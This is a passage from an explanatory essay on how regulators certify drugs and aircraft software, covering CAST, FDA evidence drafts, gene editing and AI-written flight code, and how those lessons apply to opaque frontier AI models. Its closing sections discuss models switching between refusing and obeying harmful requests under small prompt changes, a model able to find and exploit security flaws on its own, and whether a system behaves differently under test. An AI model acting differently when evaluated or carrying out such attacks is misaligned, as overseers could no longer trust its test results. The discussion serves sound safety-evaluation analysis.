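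The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested that expectation. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, which should have favoured the theory. Investigators randomly assigned 755 of these patients to keep taking encainide or flecainide and 743 to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated.

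The drugs reduced extra heartbeats, as their makers said they would, but cardiologists wrongly assumed that this would also reduce deaths. They had overlooked another effect. The usual explanation today is that both drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can start a fatal rhythm in muscle damaged by a heart attack.

CAST is now a standard warning about surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. The FDA still accepts them because waiting for deaths can take years, but in its 2026 draft it prefers direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive where these are feasible. A company that uses a surrogate must supply scientific evidence that a change in it leads to a real benefit. Drug approval therefore depends on knowledge of mechanism whenever a trial does not measure the outcome patients care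 about.

Scientists can also be wrong about what a drug acts on. In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs undergoing clinical trials* (2019), Ann Lin and colleagues used gene editing to remove the supposed targets of a group of experimental cancer drugs from cancer cells. If the drugs worked as believed, cells without the targets should have grown poorly, and the drugs should have stopped working on them. But the cells kept growing, and the drugs still killed them. The team found that one of the drugs, OTS964, actually targets a different protein, CDK11.

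These laboratory results show that an impressive but false explanation of how a drug works can persist into clinical trials, though they don't show that any of the drugs helped patients. Companies often select patients whose tumours carry the supposed target, so if the target is wrong, they may test a useful drug on the wrong people.

### Genetic evidence and the odds of success

Explanations do help companies choose which drugs to develop. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to the market. A programme has genetic support if natural variation in the gene for the drug's target is linked to the disease the drug is meant to treat.

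Before companies had a cholesterol drug that blocks the protein PCSK9, they could be fairly confident that blocking it would protect the heart. Some people inherit a broken copy of the PCSK9 gene, and in a 2006 study, Black Americans with such a copy had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease than those without one. Inheritance works somewhat like a randomised trial, since chance decides which copy of a gene a child gets from each parent.

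The developers of the PCSK9 drug evolocumab still had to run the trial. It included more than 27,000 patients, and over about two years 9.8% of those on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 11.3% of those on placebo. The drug worked, but a couple of years of treatment in later life reduced the risk much less than a lifetime of low cholesterol does.

A ratio of 2.6 is a large advantage, but success is still far from certain. If 10% of programmes without genetic support succeeded, about 26% of those with it would, so roughly three in four would still fail.

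### Do doctors need evidence of a mechanism?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether a trial can establish that a drug works without evidence of a mechanism. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish causation, researchers normally have to show both that the supposed cause is correlated with the effect and that some mechanism could connect them.

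Russo and Williamson give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution in 1847. Deaths among the mothers fell from about 18% in April to 2% in June. Many doctors were unconvinced, partly because Semmelweis had no explanation that fitted the medical theories of the time. Doctors accepted his findings decades later, when germ theory explained them. Russo and Williamson take this as evidence of how medicine establishes causes in practice.

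Defenders of trial evidence draw the opposite lesson, because mothers died while doctors waited for a theory. Jeremy Howick makes the general case in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011). Like the philosopher Alex John London, Howick points out that plausible theories have often misled doctors, and gives the drugs in CAST as one example. The body has many interacting mechanisms, and a researcher who knows one of them can easily miss another that cancels it out. Howick thinks reasoning from mechanisms can still count as evidence if the chain from treatment to outcome has no serious gaps and the researcher has allowed for the other things the treatment might do.

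A 2001 trial shows a problem with relying on trial results alone. Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections several years earlier, divided them at random into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had spent less time in hospital and had shorter fevers, and both differences were statistically significant. Readers generally put the result down to chance, because they had good reason to think that no mechanism could let prayer change the past.

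The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Williamson and others have since explained that researchers need evidence that a mechanism exists, but don't need to know its details. A large, well-run trial can supply some of that evidence by ruling out luck and bias. Lithium easily meets this standard. Scientists don't know how it works, but they have no reason to think it couldn't, and the trial results are hard to explain unless it does. The two sides disagree more about small or flawed trials, where a plausible mechanism may determine whether the result should be accepted.

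### The price of not knowing

Statistics offers a way to work out how much a believable mechanism is worth. The chance that a successful trial is a false alarm depends on how likely the drug was to work in the first place. If π is that prior probability, α is the chance that a useless drug passes and the trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, then

P(useless, given success) = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + 0.9π]

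The table uses the common threshold of one in 40 for each trial.

| Chance that the drug works before the trial | False alarms among drugs that pass one trial | False alarms among drugs that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 58% | 3.6% |

The FDA draft applies this reasoning when it warns that the usual threshold may let through too many useless drugs if the prior probability is low, as with a drug whose mechanism and disease are both poorly understood. In the 10% row, a company would have to tighten the threshold to about one in 360 to bring false alarms from a single trial down to 2.7%. It would then need roughly 50% more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a working drug.

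So a company may still develop a drug it can't explain, but may have to test it more than one whose mechanism is supported by evidence. For example, if genetic support raised the prior probability that a drug works from 10% to 26%, the chance that a positive result from one trial is false would fall from 20% to about 7%.

These figures are only as reliable as the prior probability, and assessors of aircraft software have the same problem with their prior confidence. Before CAST, many cardiologists would have assigned a high probability to the rhythm drugs saving lives. If regulators had accepted a weaker trial on that basis, they would have been less likely to catch the error.

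### From two trials to one

Since 1997, the FDA has been able to approve a drug on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". It often does so for cancers and rare diseases, and about half of the drugs it approved in 2025 had a single late-stage trial supporting them, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) examined all the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. Kaplan worries that the evidence for safety and effectiveness has weakened as a result.

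On 18 February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for biological products, proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to make this exception the rule. One trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the FDA's "default position", even for common diseases. Reviewers would have to justify asking for another trial, whereas previously a company had to persuade the FDA that one was enough.

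Makary and Prasad argued that drug discovery had become more precise, and that scientists now had ways to be confident in a result besides repeating the trial. But they said the FDA might still want two trials in some cases, such as for a drug with a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action". That could include a new drug whose mechanism was as poorly understood as lithium's.

The draft guidance on substantial evidence followed on 22 June, and it is stricter about mechanism than the article might suggest. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, but the FDA generally expects that evidence to come from other well-controlled trials. These might be trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of similar drugs that the FDA has already approved. Knowing the mechanism helps decide whether those trials are relevant. For example, if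 two infections come from similar bacteria and the drug kills both kinds in the same way, success against one infection is evidence that the drug works against the other.

Without related trials, a company needs one highly persuasive trial. It should measure something as serious as death or irreversible illness, show a clear benefit and give consistent results across groups of patients. Early studies of the drug's mechanism and dose may then be enough as confirmation. The trial has to be stronger if this confirmatory evidence is weak.

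Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) points out that the FDA may also accept a result that misses the usual statistical threshold if prior knowledge or confirmatory evidence is strong. The firm suggests asking the agency for examples of when it would loosen or tighten the threshold.

### Baby KJ and the plausible mechanism framework

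For some diseases even one ordinary trial is impossible, because only a handful of people in the world have them. KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in 2024 with a severe form of CPS1 deficiency. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and because of a fault in a single gene, his liver couldn't dispose of it. Ammonia damages the brain, and about half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy.

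Doctors and scientists in Philadelphia identified the faulty letter in one of KJ's two copies of the gene. In about six months they built a gene editor to correct it. The treatment consisted of an enzyme that changes one DNA letter into another, a guide RNA to lead the enzyme to the right place, and fatty particles to carry the instructions for both to the liver. KJ had the first dose in February 2025 and two more that spring. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia.

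With one patient and no comparison group, the case for the treatment depended heavily on biology. The team knew which letter was wrong and what the enzyme would do to it, and they had tested the editor in cells and animals.

On 23 February 2026 the FDA published a draft, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, on how companies could win approval for treatments like this. It covers severe diseases that have a known biological cause and too few patients for a randomised trial. It deals mainly with gene editing and with drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. The company must still meet the existing legal standard of substantial evidence of effectiveness, but most of the framework's five elements concern what the company knows about the disease and the drug.

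The company has to identify a specific abnormality, show that it causes the disease, and develop a treatment that acts on that abnormality or on something closely connected to it. It also needs a good record of what happens to untreated patients. It has to confirm that the treatment reached and changed its target, and show that patients got better.

Confirming that the treatment changed its target can be difficult. KJ's doctors considered taking a sample of his liver too dangerous for a sick baby, so they had to infer from his improved health that the edit had worked. The FDA would accept several kinds of evidence of such a change, including laboratory results and changes in a patient's blood.

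Records of untreated patients take the place of a placebo group. Suppose three patients receive a new treatment and all three improve. If only 5% of untreated patients ever improve, all three would improve by chance about once in 8,000 trials. If 30% do, it would happen about once in 37. Researchers therefore need to have followed enough untreated patients to know the actual rate. The FDA expects especially good records when a disease progresses slowly or unevenly, because a period when the disease is inactive can be mistaken for a cure.

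The first trial in people may also be the last before approval, so the company has to plan for that. The FDA advises companies to start recording a patient's condition as soon as they identify the patient, while scientists are still making the drug. It can also require them to keep collecting safety data after approval.

### Approving a version that no patient has taken

Many genetic diseases can each be caused by any of dozens of different mutations. An editor that works for one patient may need only a new guide RNA to work for a patient with a different mutation. Under the February draft, a company could test an editor on patients with some of these mutations and later add versions for others. For a mutation that was not in the trial, the company would have to show in the laboratory that the new version edits the right place, and check whether it cuts or changes DNA anywhere else.

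FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a second draft announced on 27 October, explains how this would work in an application. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary from a Michigan biotechnology trade association, describes the draft's central idea, the "individualized feature space". The company defines in advance which parts of the treatment may vary and by how much. The FDA would treat a new version within those limits as a manufacturing change, not a new drug. Similarly, the design space for tablets lets a company adjust its machines without asking permission each time.

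The company would still have to test each combination of guide and editor for unintended changes to DNA. It would need the FDA's approval before widening the limits, and a fundamental change could require a new application. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes the proposal as one of several recent moves by the agency to speed up personalised treatments.

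With lithium, regulators had evidence from patients but didn't know the mechanism. By contrast, a child who receives a new version of an approved gene editor may be the first person to take it, and the grounds for approving it are its mechanism, laboratory tests and results from closely related versions. If the biological account is wrong for the child's mutation, no earlier trial will have exposed the mistake. MichBio notes that the draft doesn't establish that laboratory findings will predict how patients do.

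### Objections and where the drafts stand

Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, who work on medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, support the framework for treatments made for one patient or a few. Fernandez Lynch's summary of *FDA's New "Plausible Mechanism" Pathway* gives two examples of the framework's promise: KJ's gene editor and milasen, an RNA drug that doctors in Boston made for a girl with a fatal brain disease. Milasen is also a reason for caution, because although the girl had fewer and shorter seizures on it, the disease progressed and she died about three years after treatment began.

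Fernandez Lynch and Joffe worry mainly that the framework will spread. In their comment to the FDA, which appears in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they point to a conflict between the draft and officials' public statements. The draft requires a company to justify not running a randomised trial. But Makary and Prasad had written in 2025 that the approach would also be available for common diseases, and another senior official, Tracy Beth Høeg, said that the FDA would not limit it to the rarest diseases. A company can usually run a trial for a common disease, so accepting a plausible mechanism instead would bring back the kind of reasoning that failed in CAST.

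According to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*, two industry groups, PhRMA and BIO, asked the FDA to extend the plausible mechanism program beyond rare diseases. PhRMA suggested including some chronic diseases where the science is strong and the risk is low.

Others think the evidence is too weak even for rare diseases. The National Center for Health Research, a Washington think tank, asked the FDA to strengthen its requirements for small studies without randomisation. Gentry, Chen and Yu (2026) criticise approving drugs for sale with too little evidence that they caused the improvement, and want the FDA to require companies to share their data. Timothy Yu isn't hostile to personalised treatment, since he led the team that made milasen. Sharing makes sense because each company may treat only two or three people, so a pattern of harm might appear only when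 somebody combines the records.

Patient groups have the opposite concern. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims to Help* describes fears that many rare diseases lack the records of untreated patients that the framework requires. The groups also want the framework to cover drugs that slow a disease, as well as those with dramatic effects. But a small trial without a control group can't distinguish a modest effect from the normal course of the disease.

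Fernandez Lynch and Joffe also objected that the FDA had first announced the framework in a journal article, contrary to its own rules for issuing guidance. Makary has since left, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has retreated from some of the policies announced that way, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. But the FDA has also set out both the one-trial approach and the plausible mechanism framework in draft guidance. Comments on the October draft closed on 27 November 2026. None of the three drafts is binding, and until the FDA finalises them, a company that relies on one trial or on a plausible mechanism has to persuade its reviewers case by case.

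## Certifying an aircraft part or drug that an AI designed

Regulators judge a product and the evidence about it, and rarely ask how somebody thought of it. John Cade, for example, tried lithium because of a mistaken theory about urine, and no company has had to defend that theory to sell lithium tablets. A company may be able to explain a design without being able to explain how an AI arrived at it.

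For a satellite mission launched in 2006, NASA engineers designed a small antenna with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a design and keeps the versions that score best. The antenna looked like a bent paper clip. Nobody could give a reason for each bend, but engineers could measure the wire, calculate how it would transmit and check the result in a test chamber.

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had used a similar method in the 1990s to configure a rewirable chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it relied on some cells that had no wired connection to the output, and it did worse when Thompson disabled them. It also did worse on a different part of the same chip. A safety engineer could not have said what the unconnected cells were for or listed the ways they might fail.

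Aviation and drug authorities largely tolerate an opaque design process, like the one that produced NASA's antenna. They resist a product that is itself opaque, as Thompson's circuit was, although drug regulators will accept not knowing how a medicine works in the body.

An AI's involvement changes little in the certification of a simple aircraft part. Suppose an AI designs a wing bracket with an odd, branching shape. The manufacturer still has to establish the strength of the metal, use a production method that consistently yields sound parts, and show that the bracket can carry its loads and tolerate cracks. Engineers can do all of this from the drawing.

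### When a software tool needs qualification

Software is harder because much of the evidence for it is work done by people, and a tool can take over some of that work. DO-178C addresses this through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool can be relied on for a particular job in a particular project. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output.

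Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, can introduce errors. Companies rarely qualify them, because engineers test the machine code anyway. But if a company generates source code automatically from diagrams and wants to skip reviewing that code, it has to qualify the generator.

According to *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide from the programming-tool maker AdaCore, the criteria for qualifying a tool depend on what an error in the tool could do. DO-178C combines these criteria with the level of the flight software to set a tool qualification level from 1, the strictest, to 5.

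| What the tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify skipping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The testing company Rapita Systems says that the rigour needed for a tool at the strictest levels approaches that for level A flight software. The tool's developers must write requirements for the tool itself and trace them through its design and code. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a large language model, because nobody wrote its billions of numbers to meet requirements.

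Frequent updates are a further obstacle. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks programs mathematically, says that to qualify the tool, its developers would have to specify what it does and its limits, plan how to verify it, record and resolve its faults, and make sure that projects use only the qualified version. Each release that changed the tool's capabilities might need qualifying again. Companies replace language models every few months, so a manufacturer would probably have to keep using one version.

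### Reviewing flight code written by a language model

A manufacturer can avoid qualifying a language model by checking everything it produces. If an engineer gives the model the low-level requirements for the spoiler software and asks for the code, the company can treat the result like a draft from a new programmer.

A reviewer has to trace each part of the code to a requirement. The model might have added a condition that keeps the spoilers down when engine thrust is high, perhaps because many aircraft have one. The condition may be sensible, but if no requirement calls for it, either the reviewer removes it or an engineer has to justify it as a derived requirement. The model will generate a reason if asked, but that reason may have nothing to do with why it produced the code, so an engineer has to judge whether the reason holds for this aircraft.

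The reviewer also has to read the code to confirm that it meets the requirements, fits the planned architecture and follows the project's coding standard. One such standard, MISRA C++, restricts language features that can behave unpredictably. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used PC-lint Plus, a conventional program that flags violations of the standard, to check code from five popular models. This kind of check works the same way whoever wrote the code, but it can't reveal that compliant code does the wrong thing.

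Engineers then run the usual requirement-based tests and measure their coverage. They also need to know the longest time the code could take to run on the flight computer. At levels A and B, many of these checks must be independent, so an engineer who prompts the model and then approves its code without another reviewer would probably not satisfy the standard.

Using an AI to write level A software saves little beyond the effort of coding. Most of the work goes into requirements, reviews and tests, so companies have a strong reason to automate those too.

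### When AI also writes the requirements, tests or reviews

Charrier works for Wind River, which makes operating systems used in aircraft. At a June 2026 workshop, Charrier gave two examples of where AI could help (*AI-Based Tooling*, 2026). It could work out what existing code is meant to do in order to write requirements for it, and it could generate tests from descriptions in ordinary language.

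When an AI writes requirements from existing code, it can turn a mistake in the code into a requirement. If a programmer typed "and" instead of "or" in the spoiler code, the AI may write that the spoilers extend only when both sets of wheels are down, and the code will pass every later check against that requirement. Only someone who knows how aircraft land would notice the mistake.

Generating tests from requirements keeps the proper order, but a model that writes both the code and the tests may misread a requirement the same way both times. For example, a model could take a requirement to extend the spoilers "when the wheels are on the ground" to mean both sets of wheels. If it bases both the code and the tests on that reading, the faulty code will pass.

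Suppose, for illustration, that one function in 100 contains an error and the tests miss 5% of errors. If the tests are equally likely to catch any error, about one function in 2,000 still has an error after testing. But if half of the errors come from misread requirements, and the tests repeat every misreading while still missing 5% of the other errors, about one function in 190 has an undetected error, roughly ten times as many.

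Knight and Leveson found that human programmers working separately still made some of the same errors, and a second AI model may not be independent of the first either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong on one set of test questions. That study didn't cover flight software, but a manufacturer would need evidence that its own pair of models shared fewer errors.

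If an AI review replaces a human one, the AI becomes a tool that needs qualification. The standard is quite open to black-box testing for a tool that can miss errors but not introduce them. At tool level 5, the company mainly has to state what the tool should do and show that it does so in the setting where engineers will use it, without having to explain the tool's inner design.

An AI reviewer might therefore qualify for a narrow, well-defined job, such as finding every possible division by zero. If it caught all 300 such errors planted by engineers, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it misses less than about 1% of such errors. But the planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and nobody could write an equivalent test for a job as broad as finding anything wrong with the code.

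Charrier asked whether an AI tool could qualify for certification credit without human involvement, given that its results are approximate and probabilistic. Engineers can often make a model repeat the same output by fixing its settings. The larger difficulty is that slightly rewording a requirement may change the output unpredictably.

### What aviation authorities and manufacturers have done

Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on AI that operates in service, which existing software standards fit poorly. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later. EASA also took comments on a third version of its AI concept paper until 12 August 2026.

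A EUROCAE group with chairs from Airbus and Thales is writing ED-324, an industry standard for aircraft products that contain AI. The group had aimed to publish a draft by the end of June 2026. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of the year as the planned date for the standard. It also pointed to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools in ISO 22440, a draft international standard that isn't specific to aviation. Until authorities adopt more specific rules, a manufacturer that wants to use AI-written flight code has to rely on the ordinary rules for software and tools.

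Engineers are also trying AI for certification paperwork. *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) proposes using language models to help with regulatory documents, because certification still relies heavily on manual effort. Xcert AI, a system to help engineers with compliance, was a finalist for an award at EASA's September 2026 conference, Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA has told the UN's aviation agency that AI tools may be useful to both manufacturers and authorities.

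*Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, predicts large efficiency gains but warns that the models are still prone to errors and that their output may not be good enough for safety-critical systems.

### Rentosertib

Drug companies have gone further, because a molecule that an AI proposes has to go through laboratory tests and trials anyway. Rentosertib is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years if untreated. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and then to design the molecule.

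Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe both steps. The company's software ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of scientific papers and grant applications. It ranked a protein called TNIK first. The researchers then examined the reasons for the ranking and found that TNIK was linked to several processes known to drive scarring.

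The team designed the drug to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape other scientists had already worked out. They set the software to generate molecules that would form a bond at one point in the pocket and fill a cavity behind it. The early molecules bound TNIK well, but they barely dissolved, interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs, and were broken down too fast by liver enzymes. The team reworked the molecules to fix these problems and arrived at rentosertib about 18 months after starting the search for a target.

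Chemists know the finished molecule's structure, and Ren and colleagues can say what its main parts are for. One ring, for example, is there to fill the cavity. The exact way the molecule sits in the pocket was a prediction, but the team measured how tightly it binds. They also tested it against a wide range of related proteins and found that it blocked TNIK most strongly. In this respect, rentosertib is better understood than lithium.

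Researchers then gave the drug to animals with fibrosis and to 78 healthy volunteers. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes the next trial, which took place at 22 sites in China. Investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The investigators measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath.

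The 18 patients on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98 ml (95% confidence interval 11 to 186). The 17 on placebo lost an average of 20 ml (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76). A rough calculation from those intervals gives a difference of 119 ml, with a range from about −10 to 250. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out chance, especially because the 60 mg group was one of three. The company reports similar rates of side effects in all groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

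Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in a phase III trial had taken rentosertib. According to Drug Target Review, the trial should enrol 320 patients across China and compare a daily dose with a placebo over 52 weeks. No regulator has approved the drug, and full results from the trial can't arrive before late 2027.

The AI shortened the search, but to win approval the company still has to meet the usual requirements on manufacturing, toxicity and effectiveness. China's drug regulator joined the ICH in 2017, so the international guidelines apply there too.

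### Which uses of AI the FDA wants to examine

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies when a company uses AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for a regulatory decision. It doesn't apply to drug discovery. Covered uses include reducing the number of animal studies, predicting how a drug moves through the body, analysing trial results, processing reports of side effects and choosing manufacturing conditions. The draft also excludes office work, such as writing the application, if this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

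Whether the draft applies to a model depends on how the company uses it. If a company uses a toxicity model to choose the most promising of 1,000 molecules, the draft doesn't apply. A bad choice wastes money, but later tests should expose it. The draft does apply if the company uses the model's prediction to justify skipping an animal study, because the prediction then replaces one of those tests. Tool qualification in aviation follows much the same logic.

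Companies using the FDA's seven-step process start by defining the question and what the model will do, then assess how risky it is to rely on the model. The risk depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA rates the risk as high in a hypothetical trial where a model alone decides which patients can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In another example, a model checks the amount of liquid in every vial, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the separate check reduces the risk to medium.

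The company then plans how to show that the model is credible for that use, carries out the plan, records the results and decides whether the model is adequate. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for its architecture, inputs, parameters and training data, and why the company chose that approach. In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and recommends that companies be open about how they developed the model. A company could do all of this without explaining each prediction, so the FDA is prepared to accept some evidence about a drug from opaque models.

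FDA had seen more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and the release of its draft guidance. Tala Fakhouri, the draft's listed contact for drugs, said its scope still left significant grey areas between discovery and regulatory evidence, according to RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*. The guidance was still not final in mid-2026 (Drug Discovery News, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) confirms that drugs must still have demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety.

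### When designs outrun their reviewers

Accepting an opaque design process is safe only if people can still examine the finished product and whoever checks it doesn't share the designer's mistakes. Fast or complicated AI design could undermine both conditions.

For flight software, the more immediate problem is how fast AI can produce code. A language model could write 100,000 lines in a day. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to read them once. A company under pressure might let people skim the code or have another model review it, and its review records could look the same as before.

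Manufacturers can reduce the problem by telling the AI to write shorter, simpler code and rejecting anything a reviewer can't follow, even if this makes the program slower. They can also ask for a mathematical proof that the code meets its requirements. A small conventional program can check a proof of any length, and it wouldn't be prone to a language model's mistakes. A supplement to DO-178C already allows proofs to replace some tests. But experts still have to turn the proof into certification evidence, which the *ESBMC* survey says takes significant effort. A proof also can't show that the requirements were right.

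Drug trials depend less on reviewers understanding the design, because they measure whether patients improve. But designing molecules faster doesn't shorten a year-long trial. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi warn that AI-generated candidates may arrive faster than the FDA's system can handle, and that companies will push for smaller trials or none. Both would accept models or laboratory data where these can settle the uncertainty, as they often can for biosimilars, but would still require a clinical trial for a drug aimed at a target that nobody has tested in people.

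The FDA also uses AI to speed up its own work. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's language model, Elsa, helps staff write and summarise reports, and that the agency announced plans in December 2025 to use AI agents to support reviews before approval. Several officials behind this effort have since left. If a company's AI drafts an application and the FDA's AI summarises it, both might overlook the same missing study. Epstein and Niazi want companies to test any model that supports an approval against real patients' outcomes, not only against other models.

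## Judging the comparison when the product is itself an opaque AI system

Engineers and chemists can examine a wing bracket or a drug designed by an AI, but they can't examine a frontier model in the same way, because nobody can derive its behaviour from a readable design. Whether good test results justify relying on such a model depends on how closely it resembles an aircraft or a drug, and it resembles each in different ways. The table lists seven questions to ask in order, with the answers for aircraft and drugs.

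| Question | Airliner | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| How rare must the failure be? | About one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic condition | It depends on the benefit, and harms rarer than 1 in 1,000 may appear only after approval |
| Is the thing tested the thing deployed? | Yes for exact copies of software, until someone changes it | Only if every batch matches |
| Do test conditions represent use? | Engineers pick the worst cases from their analysis | Trial patients resemble later ones, for a stated use |
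| Could the product behave differently because it is in a test? | Not normally | The molecule can't, but patients can |
| Do failures across copies share a cause? | Yes, for design faults | Sometimes, but patients and batches differ |
| Can the maker stage and reverse exposure? | Fleets grow slowly and regulators can ground them | Trials grow in stages and companies can recall stock |
| Which kinds of understanding exist? | All four, if the process works | Usually composition, purpose and process, but not always mechanism |

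### How rare the failure must be

A frontier model's failures range from a wrong date to a disaster, so the acceptable failure rate depends on what the model can do and what it has access to. For restaurant recommendations, one bad answer in 100 may be acceptable. At the other extreme, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes any foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The FAA would classify an aircraft failure that killed that many people as catastrophic.

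Such events are now plausible. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. With the right tools and access, it can do this without a person guiding each step. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for this kind of risk.

The more users a system has, the lower its rate of disasters per conversation must be. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day. At one disaster per billion conversations, it would cause one about every ten days. To expect fewer than one disaster every ten years, the developer would need a rate below one per 365 billion conversations.

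Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, a phrase that doesn't specify a failure rate. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) writes that safety-critical systems must fail no more than about once per 100 million hours, and that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this.

The drug is the closer comparison for everyday errors, because the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit and can weigh the two. The aircraft is closer for the worst failures, because they can harm those who never used the model, such as a hospital whose computers go down in an AI-assisted attack.

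### The model in the test and the model in use

A developer can copy a model exactly, so every user can have the same one that passed the tests, whereas a drug company can't make every tablet identical. But the model is only part of the product, which also includes its instructions, its tools and the filters around it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies software only as part of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and judges it by its role there. If a company connects a tested chatbot to its payment system, the chatbot can do new kinds of harm even though the model hasn't changed.

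The model may also change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. The application's owner may then be relying on tests of a model that is no longer in use.

Zietsman describes an aviation rule for reusing qualified software tools. If the tool and its environment stay the same, its qualification still counts. If only the environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, engineers analyse the effects and requalify whatever the change touches. A developer could apply the first two parts to an AI model, but the third is much harder because nobody can trace everything that retraining has altered. Aircraft software is the closer comparison here because exact copying is easy and most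 of the danger comes from changes.

### Test conversations and real conversations

People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its developer can't list all the conditions to test. Even small differences between conditions can matter. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite evidence that minor changes to the form of a prompt make leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

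Developers can make their tests more realistic. AI Brief (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI uses to estimate how a model will behave after launch. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the median error in its predictions was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, if it predicted 30 cases of some behaviour per million conversations, the true figure would be 20 or 45. Such estimates are useful for fairly common behaviour, but a sample of 1.3 million has only about a 1% chance of containing something that happens once in 100 million conversations.

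OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes failures that tests before deployment had missed. They appeared when the company gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

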